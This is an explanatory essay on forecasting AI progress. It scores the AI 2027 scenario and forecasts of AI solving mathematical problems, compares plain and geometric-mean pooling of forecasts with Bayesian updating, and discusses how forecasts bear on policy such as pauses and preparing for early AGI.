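The overall pace is an average of predictions that differed widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85%. The pace for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether the comparison was with a central run of the forecasting model or with the published curve, which contained an error. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised the overall pace to 0.75.

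A note from July raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. New data contributed to the increase, but changes in the grading may have too. The AI Futures Project had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, and about computing power in late 2025. It also acknowledged clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had hardly moved.

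The scenario has still been one of the more accurate long forecasts. It was too fast on most measures, but most other forecasters were too slow, and even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. The scenario describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later, so events falling somewhat behind it doesn't show that they were too optimistic overall.

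### Forecasting mathematical discovery

Mathematics is a harder test for forecasters because its great problems seemed to need what Armstrong and colleagues call insight, rather than grind. Their best example of grind was Moore's law, where the work of many engineers averages out to steady growth. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

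Few forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium Problem soon. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this class in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts about an easier case, in which AI solves such a problem or substantially helps. They gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but that question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

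On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Todd writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

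An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this surprise alone doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. Todd's 7% earns a Brier penalty of 0.86. In an earlier question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and because it didn't happen, their penalty was 0.0001. Fourteen months later, a 1% forecast would have earned a penalty of 0.98.

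Todd says he went wrong partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. There is still a gap. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, but by autumn 2026 only ten of the 49 open problems in a companion collection had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve these problems, so 20% is still impressive.

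| Importance of the unsolved problem | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

Some of the solved problems are below the top rows, which is evidence against the view that AI can't solve problems that require insight. The evidence is limited because the bottom rows have too few problems to estimate a success rate, and important problems aren't always the hardest.

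A few people correctly forecast AI's progress in mathematics. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) includes a forecast that a mathematician made in May 2026, after AI had settled a geometry problem from 1946. The mathematician treated finding a proof as a search for the right sequence of hints. Even if AI could then find only proofs that need few hints, the mathematician saw no reason for that limit to last unless AI searches much less efficiently than people do, and therefore bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The forecast rested on a causal argument, gave a rough date, and came true within months.

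The hint picture also shows how more computing power might lead to insight. Suppose each step has ten plausible hints, only one of them right. Finding the right sequence of five hints takes up to 100,000 attempts, and making 10,000 times as many attempts adds only four hints to the sequence. If a better model narrows each choice to three hints, the same increase adds more than eight. Better judgment and more computing both help, and companies can work on both.

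Armstrong and colleagues were right that forecasts of insight need much wider ranges than forecasts of grind. Nobody had predicted that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved in September 2026. Many forecasters seem to have mistakenly assumed that an unpredictable event must be far off, but a wide range should also include early dates.

It may also become possible to forecast how many insights will occur, even if no one can predict which problem will be solved next. Moore's law held even though nobody could predict which engineer would have the next idea. A forecaster could similarly predict how many of the remaining 39 unsolved problems AI will solve in a year, given the models and computing power available. But the record is short. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof, which tests models on unpublished research results, probably the most comprehensive benchmark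 for research mathematicians, but says it hasn't run long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

Klainerman says the creative core of mathematics is discovering and understanding concepts, which a proof doesn't necessarily involve. By that standard, AI may have automated proofs but not insight. That standard changes the test, though, because Armstrong and colleagues chose a proof as their example. Anyone who thinks AGI still depends on a deeper kind of insight should specify now what would count as one.

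### Whose record, and of what

Forecasters are easier to score than methods, because most of them mix methods. Todd extended trends, but much of his error came from his judgment about which trend to trust. Superforecasters often start with the outside view, which looks at how similar cases turned out. Their misses on AI don't show that this method fails, because they may have picked poor reference classes or known too little about language models.

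The tournament's two formulas come closest to a clean test because they involve no personal judgment once somebody has chosen the data. Trend extrapolation did well in that test. Few forecasts from causal models of AI have been settled, and those erred in different directions. AI 2027 was somewhat too fast, while the AI Futures Model was too slow about the speed-up that METR reported in November 2026. Hanson's and Davidson's outside-view forecasts concern events that may still be decades away. A fair comparison would assign forecasters to methods at random and give them all the same questions, but Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to show which factors make forecasts accurate.

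Even a good record on AI covers little time, because most of the scored forecasts looked no more than about three years ahead. Many also depend on the same few models and data sources, so someone who correctly forecasts ten benchmarks may have made only one good guess about how fast models would improve. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data, found that repeated observations relied heavily on a small number of sources and that new benchmark versions didn't always keep the same scale.

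Forecasters also choose which forecasts to revisit. Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own forecasts, as did Kurzweil, who scored himself about twice as high as outside volunteers did. Todd's verdict is more credible because he criticised his own forecasts. Published successes in mathematics are selective too. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and only 103 of those problems remained open. These figures don't give a success rate, because mathematicians seldom write a paper about a problem on which AI made no progress.

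AI progress also sped up after 2024, so almost anyone who expected more than the old trend did well. A forecaster who had always assumed that time horizons double every four months would look excellent today. From 2019 to 2023, when they doubled about every seven months, the same forecaster would have been about 35 times too high after four years. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year no better than those who expected it later, which is some evidence that being bullish wasn't enough even recently.

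Short-term accuracy is also little help in deciding whom to believe on long-term questions. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The tournament's next questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups will get a penalty above 0.8 if he does and close to zero if he doesn't.

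## Combining the methods and revising the result

The track record of these methods doesn't show which is best for questions ten years ahead, so a forecaster who uses several may get conflicting answers. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2036, a company will be selling an AI system that can do any computer-based job as well as a typical professional. The outside view gives 12%, the figure Laplace's rule produced for the next ten years after 70 years of failure. Suppose also that a trend line gives 60% and a survey of experts gives 30%, two numbers invented for this example.

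### Two ways of averaging

The plain average is (12 + 60 + 30) / 3, or 34%.

The main alternative uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three forecasts become odds of 0.136, 1.5 and 0.429. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.444, which converts back into a probability:

0.444 / (1 + 0.444) = 31%

This is the geometric mean of odds. The choice of method changes the answer by only three percentage points here, but it can matter a lot when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

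The plain average is right if exactly one of the figures is correct and you can't tell which. If one surveyor gives a building a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a trillion, the plain average is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is one in a million. Nobody should rely on the one-in-a-million figure and sleep there, because the first surveyor may be right.

The geometric mean works better than the plain average when each forecaster has weighed everything they know and each knows something the others don't. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the plain average is about 5%, and it stays at about 5% if the insider says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean drops from 1% to 0.3%, so it reflects what the insider knows.

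In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested both methods on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate. It also did better on about 850 settled Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.130 against 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score by about twice as much, from 0.130 to 0.116.

Some researchers also raise the pooled odds to a power above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. Their theory is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. This improved accuracy in Satopää's data, but on the Metaculus questions a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and did worse on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more. In the invented example, the same power would turn 31% into 12%, which is a drastic change. The theory also doesn't fit sources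 that share much of their evidence.

The plain average seems the better choice for this question. The outside view assumes that the next ten years will resemble the past 70, which can't be true if the recent pace continues, as the trend line assumes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the forecaster adds a causal model that is fitted to the same measurements as the trend line and gives 65%. The average of all four forecasts rises eight points to 42%, although nobody has measured anything new. If the forecaster instead averages the trend line and the model first and counts the result as one source, the overall average is 35%.

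The experts cause a similar problem if they have read about both, because their 30% then already includes the trend, at whatever weight they thought it deserved. If they had also considered the outside view, their 30% would already be a complete forecast, and averaging it with the other figures would count those figures twice. But it's hard to know how much survey respondents took into account.

No formula gives the right weights, so it helps to try several:

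| Outside view | Trend | Experts | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 34% | 31% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 29% | 25% |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 41% | 38% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 33% | 31% |

Changing the weights moves the forecast by as much as 13 points, and changing the averaging method moves it by four at most.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues used three methods to forecast when AI would reach their automated-coder milestone. They extrapolated METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, which was the method they preferred. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. If the gain is the speed-up minus the 1 that represents working without AI, it has to grow from 1 to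 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results, which is good practice. But the inputs were all one person's guesses, and the methods used the same model of how fast AI improves. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Within three months METR published the estimate for Anthropic that was very unlikely according to the model, so the agreement between the methods was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

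The group's November forecasts have the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on those forecasts, and several of their methods use its estimate of the speed-up. If that estimate is too high, the dates those methods produce are all too early. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

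A forecaster can check for this by listing the measurements behind each forecast and asking which forecasts would change if one measurement were wrong.

### Revising by Bayes's rule

New evidence should also change how much weight each model gets. Suppose the forecaster restates the 34% as a mixture of two models. In the slow model, AI adds little to AI research, and the milestone has a 23% chance. In the fast model, AI speeds up research a lot, and the chance is 60%. The forecaster puts 70% weight on the slow model and 30% on the fast one, which gives 34% overall.

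Researchers then find a large speed-up, to which the slow model had given a 4% chance and the fast model 20%. Bayes's rule multiplies the confidence in each model by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

confidence in the slow model = (0.70 × 0.04) / (0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.028 / 0.088 = 32%

The combined forecast rises from 34% to 48%.

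A finding supports whichever model gave it the higher probability, even if that probability was low. If the fast model had given the speed-up only 1%, the same finding would have raised confidence in the slow model to 90%.

The forecaster also has to allow for mistakes in the finding. Suppose researchers would always report a large speed-up if there was one, and would have a 10% chance of reporting one if there wasn't. The chance of such a report is then about 14% under the slow model and 28% under the fast model. Confidence in the slow model falls only to 53%, and the combined forecast rises to 40% instead of 48%. Tadepalli objected to METR's report in this way, arguing that extra computing for experiments could explain some of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI.

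Tadepalli also found people's reactions to the report "suspiciously asymmetric", though some asymmetry is correct. In the simpler example, finding a large speed-up had only about a 9% chance under the two models combined. Finding it raises the forecast by 14 points, so failing to find it should lower the forecast by a little over one point. A consistent forecaster can therefore expect many small steps down and an occasional jump up. The small steps are easy to skip because a quarter without surprises doesn't feel like evidence. Someone who revises only after dramatic news will end up with a forecast that is too high.

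The same evidence can affect two claims by different amounts, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate for each. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised strongly towards AI soon automating all AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate bears directly on how much AI already helps with research. An intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates without more chips, also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next one.

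### When all the models are wrong

Bayes's rule divides 100% of the confidence among the models on the list, even if they all predicted the evidence badly. If the probability of the speed-up had been 0.1% under the slow model and 0.5% under the fast one, both would have failed badly, but the calculation would still leave 32% for the slow model because the ratio between the two probabilities is the same.

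A forecaster can avoid this by reserving some probability for "something else", meaning that neither model is right. Suppose the forecaster gives this 10% from the start, splits the rest between the two models in the same proportions as before, and guesses that such a speed-up would have a 10% chance if neither model is right. After the finding, the probability of "something else" rises to about 83%. The exact figure means little because the second 10% was a guess, but the large rise is a clear reason to look for a third explanation.

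The reserve also limits how confident the final forecast can be. Suppose the forecaster keeps 20% for the possibility that every model is wrong, and in that case falls back on the experts' 30%. A forecast of 40% then drops only to 38%, but a forecast of 95% drops to 82%.

Professional forecasters usually make this adjustment by judgment. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an "all-things-considered" forecast is one that includes adjustments to the model's output. In August 2026 the three forecasters made different adjustments to their own versions of the model:

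- Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.
- Lifland again moved his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages, but by less than he had with the AI 2027 model, because people had tested the new one more thoroughly.
- Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier, because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to mid-2027.

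You would get Halstead's cut by assuming a 20% chance that the model is wrong and, if it is wrong, a 20% chance that an automated coder arrives by 2030 and a 40% chance that one arrives by 2035. Stating these assumptions lets other people dispute them.

Unknown mistakes can make a forecast too late as well as too early. In August, Lifland thought he had been right to push his dates back, but evidence that arrived in November pointed to faster progress than the model had predicted. Unless forecasters have a reason to expect errors in one direction, they should allow for model error by widening the range on both sides.

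### Making the forecast usable

A bare "38%" is not much use to anyone else. The invented forecast might read like this:

*There is a 38% chance that by 31 December 2036 a company will be selling an AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every computer-based job as well as a typical professional. Other reasonable weights and readings of the evidence give roughly 25% to 50%. This assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development.*

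If the forecaster has worked out a whole distribution, the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% are worth adding.

Forecasters often leave out their policy assumption. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't been clear about theirs. Their published notes implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there wouldn't be any. They decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To predict what will actually happen, a reader has to adjust such a forecast for policy. If a slowdown has a 25% chance and would cut the probability of the milestone from 38% to 15%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 38% + 0.25 × 15%, or about 32%.

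The forecaster should also list in advance the observations that would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues give two examples that would prompt rethinking plans that assume AGI is far off: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both need more precise wording, since people will disagree, for instance, about what "substantially" means.

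Sarma and colleagues recommend using such triggers to decide when to reassess, rather than to set off a policy automatically. It's hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and people dispute what it means once AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

A forecaster can commit to more than a policymaker can, by writing down in advance how likely each possible observation is under each model, such as 4% under one and 20% under another. When the result comes in, much of the revision is arithmetic, and it's harder to claim that a favourite model had predicted it.

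### Forecasts tied to decisions

According to Sarma and colleagues, governments and companies have made little use of forecasts, partly because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the date of the event would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

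The proposed waiting period before companies use new models for AI research is a good example. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, a 60-day wait gained only 126 days, and they concluded that his proposals would not gain enough time to meet his own target.

The decision also determines how precise the forecast needs to be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government can set up a team to test AI systems for $10 million, and that having no such team when the milestone arrives would cost $100 million. The team is worth the money if the probability of the milestone is above 10%, so a forecast of 25% leads to the same decision as one of 50%. If a different programme would prevent the same loss for $40 million, the programme is worth the money only if the probability is above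 40%, so the choice of weights matters.

People can also agree on when superhuman AI will arrive and still want different policies. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. A better forecast of the arrival date wouldn't settle their dispute, since they also disagree about how long it would take to make superhuman AI safe.

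### Forecasts that change what happens

An AI forecast can change how fast people build AI, whereas an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. Optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent and may bring regulation sooner. Pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make governments complacent.

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a self-fulfilling forecast. The American chip industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to do the same. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend continued so reliably partly because an entire industry was trying to continue it, so it is weaker evidence that trends nobody has adopted as a target will continue.

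A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 to argue for a pause. If governments agreed to one and no such AI arrived, the forecast wouldn't be wrong, because it assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Readers who left out that condition would count it as a miss. But a condition like this can become an excuse for a failed forecast, so the forecaster should say beforehand what would count as a substantial slowdown.

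### Preparing for several dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for early AGI the way military planners prepare for some attacks they think unlikely, without first agreeing on the odds. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, the damage could be severe, but if they prepare and it arrives in 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that are useful anyway.

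They also give reasons not to rely too heavily on early dates. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors or hold back useful research. Taken to extremes, the argument that the damage could be severe could justify almost any precaution. Even a rough estimate of the probability helps, because it sets some limit on what a precaution is worth.

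They recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, and timing other measures according to the evidence they need. Safety and security rules should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem before anyone sells it. Job policies can respond to measured effects on employment and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to build them before the effects show up in the statistics.

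If the company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, many of these preparations won't be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise starting immediately and prioritizing measures that governments can carry out quickly.
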